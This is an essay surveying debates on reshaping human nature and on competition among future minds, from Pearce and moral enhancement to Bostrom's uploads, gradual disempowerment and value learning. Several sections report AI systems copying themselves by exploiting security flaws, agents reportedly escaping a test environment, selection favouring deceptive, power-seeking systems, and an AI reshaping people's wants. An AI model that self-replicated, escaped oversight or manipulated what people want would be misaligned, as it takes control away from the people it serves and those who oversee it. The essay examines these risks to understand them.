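The British philosopher David Pearce (1995) argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* that people should use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to eliminate every unpleasant experience, in animals as well as humans, and predicts that this will happen within about a thousand years. He thinks pain and misery exist because they served our ancestors' genes, and that this gives people no reason to keep them. Bostrom and Sandberg partly agree. They think raising people's usual level of happiness, or reducing emotions such as jealousy and despair, would pass their test for the same reason.

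Pearce anticipates the objection that blissful people would do nothing. For example, laboratory rats with electrodes in the brain's reward circuits stimulate themselves for days and neglect food and sleep. Pearce expects people to prefer "gradients of bliss", in which some experiences are better than others but none are bad. He adds that many euphoric states make people more active, because they depend on dopamine, a brain chemical that strengthens motivation.

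Suppose a person's experiences range from −10 for a severe burn to +10 for the happiest moments, and a genetic change adds 40 to all of them. The burn now scores 30 and the happiest moments 50. Someone who always chooses the better experience would make the same choices as before, because adding the same amount to every option does not change their order. In principle, a being could avoid burns without ever suffering.

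But pain also interrupts people who are attending to something else. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), the surgeon Paul Brand, writing with Philip Yancey, described trying to build a substitute for pain for patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet through leprosy. His team fitted gloves and socks with pressure sensors that triggered a warning sound, but patients who wanted to finish a task ignored it. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, and patients switched the device off when it got in the way. Brand concluded that a warning has to be unpleasant and beyond the patient's control. A mind designed to respond to a drop from 50 to 30 might be unable to ignore it, but no one has tested this.

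Cameron's case only partly supports Pearce. She shows that someone can be cheerful nearly all the time and still lead an active life, and her kindness to the van driver suggests that people can respond to others' fear without feeling much fear themselves. But she often fails to notice burns, and does not seem to feel them as slightly less pleasant experiences, so her case is not evidence that gradients of pleasure could serve the function of pain.

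Low mood and anxiety raise a similar difficulty. Nesse has suggested that low mood helps people give up goals they cannot reach. Pearce himself describes people with mania who are too euphoric to believe anything is wrong, even as they run into debt or develop delusions. He points out that some people have high spirits all their lives without mania, and expects future people to combine their stability with greater happiness. That may be possible, and learning how such people recognise failure would be valuable. Until we know, relieving suffering that serves no purpose, such as chronic pain after an injury has healed, is a much safer aim than abolishing the capacity to suffer.

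### Moral psychology in a technological world

Some traits harm others more than they harm the people who have them. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human moral psychology has become dangerous.

1. People's moral dispositions evolved in small groups with simple tools.
2. So people care most about those close to them and about the near future, and feel responsible mainly for harm they cause directly.
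3. Technology now allows a few people to kill millions, and allows millions of people to damage the climate together without any of them feeling responsible.
4. Moral teaching has changed people too slowly to keep up with technology.
5. So researchers should look for drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice, to use alongside education.

The danger from the few grows with the number of people who have the means to do great harm. Suppose 1,000 people could release a deadly virus, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that somebody does it is about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. If 10,000 people had the means, it would almost certainly happen within the century. A treatment that made everyone half as likely to do it would roughly halve the yearly risk, but the risk would hardly change if only well-meaning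 people volunteered. In a 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu argued that a safe treatment should probably be compulsory, like education.

No such treatment exists. Persson and Savulescu discussed the hormone oxytocin, which made people more trusting in some experiments. Other experiments found that it made people favour their own group, which could worsen conflict, and later attempts to repeat the trust findings had mixed results.

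Bostrom and Sandberg consider a hypothetical drug that increases compassion. Evolution could easily have made people more compassionate, so extra compassion probably reduced inclusive fitness, perhaps because more compassionate people spared enemies who came back or helped people who never repaid them. People who care about peace may welcome these effects, so the drug passes the test as a benefit to society, though it may still be bad for the person who takes it.

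Widespread use of a drug that reduces aggression could also reward those who refused it. In Maynard Smith and Price's hawk-dove model, if winning a contest gains 2 and an injury loses 10, the population settles at one hawk in five, and hawks and doves each gain 0.8 per contest on average. If a drug turned nine-tenths of the hawks into doves, the remaining hawks would average 1.88. The less aggressive population might therefore need better policing, at least until nearly everyone had been treated.

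The philosopher John Harris objected to moral enhancement in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He quoted God's claim in *Paradise Lost* to have made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thought that choosing well has value only if people could have chosen badly, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove that value. He also thought that much wrongdoing comes from false beliefs, such as those that support racism, which education and reasoning can correct.

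Persson and Savulescu replied that a kind person who could never bring herself to torture a child is no less free than other people. If a drug made someone kind by making him more sensitive to other people's suffering, he would still act for reasons, the same ones that kind people already have. They added that freedom is only one value, and preventing mass murder may be worth some loss of it. Their reply works well for a drug that increases sympathy, but much less well for a device that blocks violent acts whatever the person wants. Harris's objection also has more force if the treatment is compulsory, because a government that could choose its citizens' moral dispositions might choose obedience.

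### Widening moral concern through institutions

*The Evolution of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell, 2018) disputes the claim that moral teaching and institutions change people too slowly. Over the past three centuries, many societies abolished slavery, gave women legal rights and restricted cruelty to animals. Human genes changed far too little in that time to explain these changes, so people with much the same inherited moral psychology must be capable of both narrow and wide moral concern.

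They explain this by proposing that moral psychology responds to conditions. When ancestral groups faced infectious disease, violent neighbours or shortages, suspicion of outsiders protected them, and signs of such threats still set it off. When people are healthy, safe and prosperous, they can include others more safely, and institutions such as public health services, fair courts and trade make those conditions more common. Propaganda that calls foreigners parasites or vermin has the opposite effect by making people feel threatened when they aren't. On this view, hostility to strangers can still change with conditions in adulthood, unlike height, which is largely fixed by then.

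If Buchanan and Powell are right, societies can reduce hostility without removing anyone's capacity for it, and can correct mistakes as they go. They do not rule out biomedical enhancement, but they think its advocates underestimate what culture has already achieved. Their evidence that moral concern has widened is stronger than their evidence for why. Wealth, education, religious movements and the campaigns of excluded people all played some part, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of safety and health.

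Persson and Savulescu could also answer that progress that depends on security may fail when people need it most. A changing climate could bring food shortages and migrations that make people suspicious of outsiders just when countries need to cooperate. Institutions would then have to work against people's fears, which might be easier if people had stronger sympathies.

Neither approach does much to stop one person who wants to release a virus. Moral enhancement would have to reach someone who is unlikely to volunteer, and even a generous and secure society has a few murderers. But governments can control access to dangerous viruses and the equipment for making them without changing anyone's moral psychology.

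## Forecasting which traits competition would remove

A trait can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If minds that lack it gain resources or copy themselves faster than minds that have it, it will become rarer, even if everyone who has it wants to keep it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how such competition might remove most of what makes human life worth living.

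### The case against trusting evolution

Bostrom begins with what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will continue to go well if people leave it alone. Its grounds are that life on Earth began without consciousness and went on to produce minds, language and science, and that in the past few centuries people have become healthier, richer and better informed. The name comes from Pangloss, the character Gould and Lewontin had used to criticise their fellow biologists.

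One objection is that the record may be due to luck. Suppose that on 999 of every 1,000 planets where life arose, it died out before intelligent beings evolved. Only those on the remaining planet could look back, and they would see an unbroken run of success. They would see the same record if the odds of survival had been good, so they could not infer the odds from it.

Bostrom's main objection is that even a reliable process may change direction when conditions change, though he does not predict that it will. He thinks people have no strong reason to believe either that the outcomes he describes are the default or that they are not.

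### Outsourced minds and endless work

His first scenario starts with "uploading", scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload could hire a better arithmetic module than its own, then a language module, and finally an executive module to read its goals and manage its life. Some uploads might prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, but more efficient rivals would gradually displace them.

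Competition might produce a rich and complex society in which nobody was conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. People already judge companies this way, valuing them only for what they do for human beings. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, because he thinks a conscious machine matters as much as a conscious person.

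The scenario depends on hired modules working well together. If an arithmetic module had to be fitted to one particular language module, they might not, and the most efficient unit might then be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no reason to be confident of it, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

*Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay by Kaj Sotala, compares the outsourcers to a laboratory experiment. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material on a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The shortest strands copied fastest. After 74 generations the material had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because the parts that had let the virus live in the wild were no longer needed. The comparison is imperfect because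 an economy rewards many different abilities, while copying was the only task on Spiegelman's dish.

In Bostrom's second scenario, minds remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. He lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport among the things people do for their own sake. Ancestors inclined to do them left more descendants, but the fittest way to live in future may be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for a flourishing life, for conscious beings who still spend some of their resources on such things.

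### A temporary escape from scarcity

Bostrom thinks people can enjoy themselves as much as they do today partly because human nature is out of equilibrium with its surroundings. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate eggs or sperm whenever a clinic would take them, but hardly anyone does. If technology stopped changing, selection would slowly correct this. People might evolve a direct wish for descendants or a horror of contraception, or a religion that encouraged large families might spread before people's genes had changed much. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist group whose women had nine children on average in the mid-twentieth century. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so a culture can also lose such a trait quickly.

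Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for two centuries because people want few children, and because children take some fifteen years to mature. Uploads would have no such delay, since each copy would already be an adult. If an upload and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty days. No economy could grow that fast, so incomes would fall until an upload could barely pay for the computer it ran on. Any upload that spent money on poetry would then have fewer copies than one that did not.

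AI systems that copied themselves freely would face the same pressure. Biological humans would not face it for many generations, if at all, so the forecast is urgent only if faster-reproducing minds appear and nobody limits their copying.

### Would display keep art alive?

Our ancestors danced and told jokes even when they were poor and closer to equilibrium. Biologists explain much apparently useless behaviour as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail and still escape predators, so peahens do well to choose mates by their tails. Some researchers explain music in the same way. If future minds also needed to prove their qualities to one another, they might keep art and play for that purpose.

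Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves need no mates. Future minds may also have easier ways to prove what they are like. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Finally, some costly signals have little value in themselves, so any signalling that survived might be more like "the toad's monosyllabic croak" than a nightingale's song. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and young men in gangs prove their courage by fighting.

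The point about mates is the weakest, because people also show off to allies and rivals, and uploads would still have both. The point about auditing is stronger, though an auditor can more easily check what someone owns than predict how they will behave in a crisis. Signalling would also preserve only the outward behaviour, since a mind could play music beautifully to impress its rivals without enjoying it.

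### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom points out that "outcompeted" can mean two things. Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or they might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrank towards zero.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose agents who care only about growth start with 1 per cent of all resources and increase their holdings by 3 per cent a year. Eudaemonic agents start with 99 per cent and grow by 2 per cent a year, because they spend the difference on enjoying themselves. The growth-focused agents have to make up a factor of 99, and they gain a factor of 1.03/1.02 each year, so the two groups have equal shares after

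*t* = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 471 years.

The table shows the eudaemonic agents' holdings at various times, as multiples of their starting holdings. The last column shows their holdings if the total cannot grow and the shares change as before.

| Year | Eudaemonic agents' share | Their holdings, if both groups keep growing | Their holdings, if the total is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
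| 200 | 93% | 52 | 0.94 |
| 471 | 50% | 11,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 400 million | 0.006 |

If both groups can keep growing, the eudaemonic agents are 11,000 times richer than at the start by the time their rivals catch up, and they spend 11,000 times as much on enjoyment. After a thousand years they own less than 1 per cent of all wealth but are richer still. If total wealth is fixed, every gain by their rivals is a loss to them, and a share below 1 per cent leaves them close to extinction.

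Growth cannot continue at these rates for ever. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than an unchecked population would grow. If matter were spread evenly through space, the amount within reach would increase with the cube of time, so after 1,000 years it would grow by only 0.3 per cent a year. From then on, agents who wanted to grow faster would have to take resources from others.

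The outcome depends on property rights. If courts enforced them perfectly, the eudaemonic agents could keep what they had, but unowned resources would go to whoever reached them first. If existing owners held a millionth of the resources within reach, eudaemonic agents who kept all their property but claimed nothing new would end up with less than a millionth of the total.

Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because those resources could have supported worthwhile lives. People who want their descendants to live well might be satisfied with a millionth of the resources if those descendants were safe and prosperous, but people who want as many good lives as possible would not. A small share could also still be a large amount if growth-focused agents enlarge the total. Bostrom himself says that property-owning robots without consciousness could leave eudaemonic agents better off.

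### Changing what competition rewards

People could try to avoid these outcomes by preventing growth-focused agents from arising. Uploads could check that each copy was identical to the original, but minds also change by learning, and combinations of modules may behave unexpectedly. A society that stopped all such changes would have to ban experimentation and reorganisation. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. Bostrom therefore expects prevention to help only in particular cases, such as laws against building AI with goals hostile to human values.

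He puts more hope in changing what competition rewards. Laws and customs already affect who prospers, and a government could tax outsourcing and use the money to support eudaemonic minds. A tax is better than a ban because companies could still outsource the tasks where outsourcing helped most. In the invented example, an annual tax of just under 1 per cent on the growth-focused agents' holdings would cut their growth from 3 per cent to 2 and keep each group's share constant.

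Bostrom gives three reasons why people who value eudaemonic lives might fail to fund them without a tax. More productive rivals might rob these people or buy favourable laws. The descendants of those who value such lives might come to want other things. And if a million people want such lives to exist in the far future, each may spend the money on something else, knowing that one contribution will make almost no difference.

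A country that adopted the tax would grow more slowly than a neighbour that did not, so selection would act between countries. The slower country might drop the policy before its neighbour overtook it. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that everyone shared and enforced.

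The conclusion follows only if slower-growing countries cannot protect themselves. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a small country could keep its own laws indefinitely, though it would lose its share of whatever others claimed. Minds that could commit permanently to an alliance might also win protection by joining the winning side in a war. Bostrom considers this possible but thinks it would use up a lot of resources, and notes that the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

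Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, with no rival to defeat it and no neighbour to which its victims could flee. Even a well-meaning singleton might enforce a mistaken idea of which lives are worthwhile. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, compares controlling competition this way to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Sotala doubts that a singleton would work. Bostrom says only that it may be the only remedy if the bad outcomes are the default, and he treats what people should promote now as a separate question.

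### Descendants who want descendants

The economist Robin Hanson shares much of the forecast but rejects the remedy. In *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), he predicts that after enough further evolution our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will simply value having more descendants, and will know that they do. Yudkowsky explained people's many separate desires by the inability of ancestral brains to understand inclusive fitness, but Hanson expects future minds to understand it. A mind that aimed directly at having descendants could work out what to do in new circumstances, while a mind with a collection of old desires might not.

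This also weakens Bostrom's second remedy. Hanson argues that if a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing it. They might appear eudaemonic to tax inspectors while caring only about reproducing.

Hanson questions whether altruism leaves civilisation better off. Someone who builds a useful bridge and has fewer descendants as a result helps people today, but leaves a future with fewer people inclined to build bridges. The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop evolution, which would require a strong civilisation-wide government and would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He thinks such a civilisation would probably rot, and that avoiding the change isn't worth it.

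Hanson gives good reasons to expect values that reduce reproduction to become rarer, but rarity does not make them less worth having. As Bostrom says, a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, and nobody would call its victory good. The bridge-builder may also have good reason to help people who exist now, even if the future contains fewer bridges. Hanson's prediction depends on continued selection among minds that differ. He allows that maximising reproduction may also serve other values in some stable situations, but he thinks these would be hard to maintain.

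### Selection among AI systems

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarises the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that selection of this kind is already starting to act on AI systems. According to Lewontin, natural selection needs only that individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many different systems, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects companies and armies under pressure to choose systems that deceive people and seek power. A system told to avoid being caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes get better results.

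In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the three conditions too. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and have mostly chosen docile ones. Developers likewise choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. Developers also borrow ideas from unrelated systems and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection in animals mostly makes small changes within separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

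The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They are less reassured by breeder scenarios, however. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues (2026) argue that people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, exploiting security flaws to do so.

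Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that people bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He thinks current AI systems have no drives of their own and would sit idle forever if nobody gave them a task. He still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. One reader objected that OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

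That incident shows that agents can escape without any drive to survive, but not that selfish agents have begun to outbreed obedient ones. Boudry's comparison with dogs is also less comforting than he suggests, because breeders often get traits they did not want. People who wanted dogs with flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. If companies choose agents for finishing tasks, they may also get agents that ignore rules that are in the way.

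Regulators would need to know when an AI system bred under human control was beginning to evolve outside it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to detect this. It would examine the whole system around a model, since a model that is harmless by itself might become part of a system that can copy and vary itself.

### Institutions that no longer need people

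*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well, but they do not do so automatically.
2. They do so because people steer them, for example by voting and shopping, and because they depend on human work and thought.
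3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies use their money to influence governments.
6. People could therefore lose control over resources and events, and eventually even the means to feed themselves.

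In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Governments also need people as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even dictators some reason to keep them healthy and educated. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do so.

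Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy. These closely match Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted. To show what relative disempowerment might be like, they describe Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

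The argument about culture bears most directly on human traits. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, an ideology could harm people without limiting its own spread. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about it online, and models from other companies could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

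*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair for forecasts with dates, since the upheaval they describe might itself slow AI development. But an interruption would only postpone the problem unless people used the time to secure their position. Income from shares or a state pension could replace wages, and many people already live on such income. But they rely on governments to protect it, and the argument is that governments would have less reason to do so.

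### Selection on human genes

Competition could also change human beings genetically. Brooks (2024), in *Smaller brains?*, compares this with the domestication of dogs, which began unintentionally when people drove away the more aggressive wolves. If AI took over much of our remembering, people with smaller brains might do just as well, and selection might then favour smaller heads because they make birth safer. It might also favour people who can resist time-consuming social media, or who do not feel lonely without human company. Brooks expects friendship, intimacy and trust to be among the traits most affected, because AI engages them most.

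He calls this speculation. According to SciTechDaily, he concludes that the genetic effects are likely to be small compared with the immediate effects on people's lives and culture. *Pan-Evo*, a 2024 review of the evolution of information, explains why the genetic effects might also be slow. Gene variants for small brains are usually rare and recessive, so only people who inherit two copies show the effect.

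Suppose such a variant makes up 1 per cent of the copies of its gene, and people with two copies have 1 per cent more children than others. At first only one person in 10,000 has two copies, so the variant would take about 9,000 generations, or more than 200,000 years, to reach 10 per cent. Selection can work much faster on traits that depend on many common variants, as in dog and cattle breeding, but even then it needs many generations, whereas a taste for solitude could spread by habit within one.

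### Can humane values compete?

Carlsmith expects AI to do almost every job better than humans in the long run, but he separates doing the work from the values that direct it. Human values could still direct AI's work, as parents' love directs a guard they hire to protect their children. What humans care about could therefore survive even if humans cannot compete as workers.

Some competition harms everyone involved. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer to spend the money on something else, and they can stop if they can trust each other to keep an agreement. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, but he worries more about contests in which good values are a handicap.

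A common reason for thinking they are not is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that an agent with good values can gather resources just as a ruthless rival does and differ only in how it finally uses them. In the invented example, the eudaemonic agents could save as much as their rivals, grow by 3 per cent a year, and enjoy themselves later. Hanson's selection would favour them as much as agents who wanted descendants for their own sake. But to enjoy anything, they would eventually have to stop copying their rivals.

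Carlsmith's hardest case is what he calls a "locust", an agent that wants only to consume and expand as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even making paperclips, would refuse to do this and might fall behind. That agent could not bargain with the locust, because the locust likes burning galaxies. Agents with good values may also be slower because they protect fragile humans, stop to reflect on whether they are doing right, or refuse to lie.

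How much this matters depends on whether settlers can hold a galaxy against attackers. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack, so unrestrained locusts would destroy only about a fifth of the future's expected value. Nobody has experience of war between galaxies, so these figures are little more than guesses. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require limits on locusts, despite the dangers posed by whoever imposed them.

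The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, is more hopeful, because competition produced human values. Groups whose members cooperate beat people alone, so selection favoured affection and friendship. It favoured anger because cooperation fails when cheats go unpunished, and curiosity because animals that explore find better ways to live. Competition has not reduced life to one perfect organism either. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they remain diverse, partly because when one type becomes common, selection favours others that specialise against it. Millidge thinks these values evolve only under certain conditions, and considers how AI systems might fail to meet them.

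| Condition for cooperative values | What might happen among AI systems |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | A few systems become much stronger than all the rest |
| Both sides can gain by dealing with each other | Systems with single, opposed goals have little to trade |
| Cheating is possible, and others can punish it | Systems read one another's internal states, so nobody can cheat |
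| Agents meet again and remember | Memory improves, but systems may merge instead of trading |
| Agents can communicate well | Systems communicate much better than humans |
| Agents cannot calculate the best move every time | Powerful systems work out exactly when cheating pays |

Better memory and longer lives would make cooperation easier, since returning favours is more worthwhile when partners are likely to meet again. But Millidge regards a rule such as "do not steal" as a short cut for minds that cannot work out the consequences of every theft. Systems that could work them out might still behave well most of the time, without having anything a moral philosopher would call values.

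The requirement that cooperating parties have roughly equal power is the most worrying one for humans. People cooperate far more reliably with each other than with pigs, which cannot punish them or offer them much in trade. AI systems might cooperate well among themselves and treat humans as people have treated pigs. Kindness to those who cannot repay it is therefore among the traits most likely to disappear if competition determines what survives, while curiosity and the ability to keep agreements are among the safest. It is harder to predict whether consciousness would survive. Carlsmith thinks any intelligent agent that can model itself may be conscious, in which case even a galaxy full of locust-like agents would contain experiences, though perhaps not pleasant ones.

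Millidge suggests making as many AI systems as possible with broadly good values, even if those values differ, so that together they could restrain any that lack them. This would avoid giving control to a single power, but it would work only while the systems with good values remained stronger than the others.

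## Choosing a standard that holds while people change

Millidge's plan to build many AI systems with broadly good values needs some way to tell which values are good. So does Bostrom's tax, because somebody has to decide which minds deserve the money. The simplest answer is to give people what they want, but that works only if those wants are hard to change.

Suppose the people of some country want to spend their evenings with friends. Their government could shorten the working day and build more cafés. If it had a safe drug that made people content to sit alone, it could hand that out instead for less money. Either policy would satisfy people's wants. The appetite-reducing drug Ozempic already lets people weaken a desire they would rather not have. If persuasion, drugs or gene editing could also weaken affection, curiosity or the sense of fairness, we could no longer tell from people's wants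 which future to aim for.

### Learning what people want

Value learning is the proposal that an AI should work out what humans value from evidence and act on that. Its designers would give it the goal of serving human values, whatever those are, and some initial guesses to revise, rather than a list of values. Suppose the AI thinks a patient is equally likely to care most about living longer or about staying at home. People who care most about living longer refuse a hospital bed one time in ten, and people who care most about staying at home refuse nine times in ten. If she refuses, the probability that she cares most about staying at home rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Such a system has a reason to listen when people correct it, because their corrections are also evidence of what they value.

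People also want things because they are ignorant or hasty. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, therefore proposed that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would act on these improved wishes where they agreed. Tarleton (2010), in a report also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents this as an alternative to programming a moral theory into the AI.

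Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition as a starting point. He wrote on a mailing list that extrapolated humankind might choose to change the process or replace the AI with something else. He also added a note to his 2004 paper saying that it had gone out of date within two days, though the text "isn't too far from the mark". According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the main problems are that nobody knows how to write such a program and that human values might not converge.

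Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who has written about value learning, adds that working out what people would want if they had grown up farther together seems to require forecasting how a culture would develop. Cultures may be as chaotic as the weather. If errors in the forecast doubled every ten years, a small initial error would be about a million times larger after two centuries. An AI would also have to predict its own future discoveries, which it could hardly do faster than by making them. Yudkowsky's extrapolation is hypothetical and need not match real history, but if tiny differences in the calculation led to very different wishes, there would be no single answer to find.

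### Evolved preferences as a definition

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes a firmer starting point by defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved as social animals. These include a liking for flowers, seashores, temperatures of about 24°C, honesty and fairness. Some serve the individual, such as the desire to have all the money in every bank in town, while others help people live together, such as the sense that most of that money belongs to someone else.

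Dearnaley wants a definition that comes from an existing science. A science that explains people's preferences can also be used to predict when those preferences will mislead them. With such a definition, AI systems could begin their research without first settling disputes that have occupied moral philosophers for thousands of years. Dearnaley also uses the science to work out whom an AI should serve. Fairness evolved in groups larger than close family, and it means that members of the group count equally. Since trade now connects nearly everyone, Dearnaley concludes that an AI should serve all human beings and, to some extent, their dogs and cats.

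Evolved preferences leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, so they form what mathematicians call a partial ordering. Suppose that in future E humanity is extinct, in F people have great personal freedom and loose communities, and in C they have close communities and less freedom. Evolved preferences put E last but may not rank F against C. Of the six possible rankings, only F > C > E and C > F > E put extinction last, and either would be compatible with human values. An AI that wanted everyone dead so that it could make more paperclips would have an incompatible ranking. Dearnaley expects different societies to choose differently between futures like F and C, depending on their circumstances.

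He admits that the field is far too immature to give an AI a detailed account of human values, and that much of it consists of "plausible just-so-hypotheses". AI systems would have to more or less finish evolutionary psychology, and probably much of neurology and psychology too. He thinks the field is already advanced enough to show an AI that it should not kill everyone, which is true, but people can know that without evolutionary psychology. The definition would matter more in unfamiliar situations, where an AI could not just ask people what they prefer and would have to know why they prefer it. Doubts about evolved function do the most harm in those situations.

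Dearnaley also expects AI systems to ask what to do about preferences that no longer suit people's environment, such as the taste for sugar. The systems could let people eat themselves to death, act on the tastes people would have if they had fully adapted to modern life, or invent better versions of Ozempic. He says evolutionary psychology does not settle this, but societies already have a rough answer. They leave people alone when little is at stake and use warnings, nudges and shame when the danger is greater. Most people approve, because they like sugar but do not want to die. If no easy remedy exists, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want if they met Yudkowsky's conditions and were also "more evolved".

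One commenter said this made the proposal a continuation of Yudkowsky's idea, and Dearnaley largely agreed. The weakest part of the proposal is the phrase "more evolved". People fully adapted to modern life would probably dislike contraception, and few people who use it would accept that dislike as an improved version of their own wishes. Dearnaley would extrapolate only by "a certain distance", but he doesn't say how to measure it.

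### Conflict, dominance and tribalism

Another commenter objected that human values conflict, as politics shows, and that copying them into an AI would be dangerous. Human nature includes ambition and a desire to dominate others, which may be worse in a powerful machine than a desire to survive. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what nearly everyone shares, and that a well-designed AI would defend people's right not to be killed without claiming the same right for itself, just as it can know that people like flowers without wanting any. This answers the worry about an AI that wants power, but an AI could still serve people who want power over one another.

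The same commenter thought that deriving values from evolutionary psychology would encourage tribalism, because concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley answered that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one's tribe. He is surely right, but he based his answer on the consequences of tribalism, not on evidence that people inherit a universal concern. An AI that took people's evolved preferences as its standard might favour insiders, as many societies do, unless people also told it which preferences to correct.

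Adams (2020), in *Moral Decisions about Human Germ-line Modification*, doubts that evolved morality is a sound basis for decisions about editing human genes, partly because selection also produced the urge to kill. Another reason for doubt is that gene editing could alter the moral sense itself, so people would be using their own moral judgement to decide what moral judgement their descendants should have.

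Adams proposes instead to rely on features that he thinks people would keep however their genes changed: awareness of themselves and others, life in communities, and dependence on other living things. From these he derives equal worth, peace, secure access to necessities, freedom, fair opportunity, and respect for communities and other forms of life. Most people today could accept this list, but gene editing might produce people who cared little for company, and self-aware beings may not think one another equal. Adams takes equal worth from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people must treat one another as ends and not merely as means. That principle may be right, but people could remain self-aware and stop believing it.

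### A weather vane on a car

An AI that understood human values perfectly could still change them. Dearnaley compares this to programming a self-driving car to follow a weather vane mounted on its front, when the car's own motion turns the vane. An AI that serves people's wants would also talk to them, teach their children and design their medicines, so it would affect what they wanted next.

An AI whose goal is to serve human wants can change those wants without changing its goal. Many AI theorists expect an intelligent system to protect its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he does not want people to die. But protecting the goal of serving human wants does not protect the wants themselves. The AI might have a reason to make people want simple things, which are easier to provide. At present, shared genes limit how far a culture can change people,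 but gene editing and brain implants could remove that limit.

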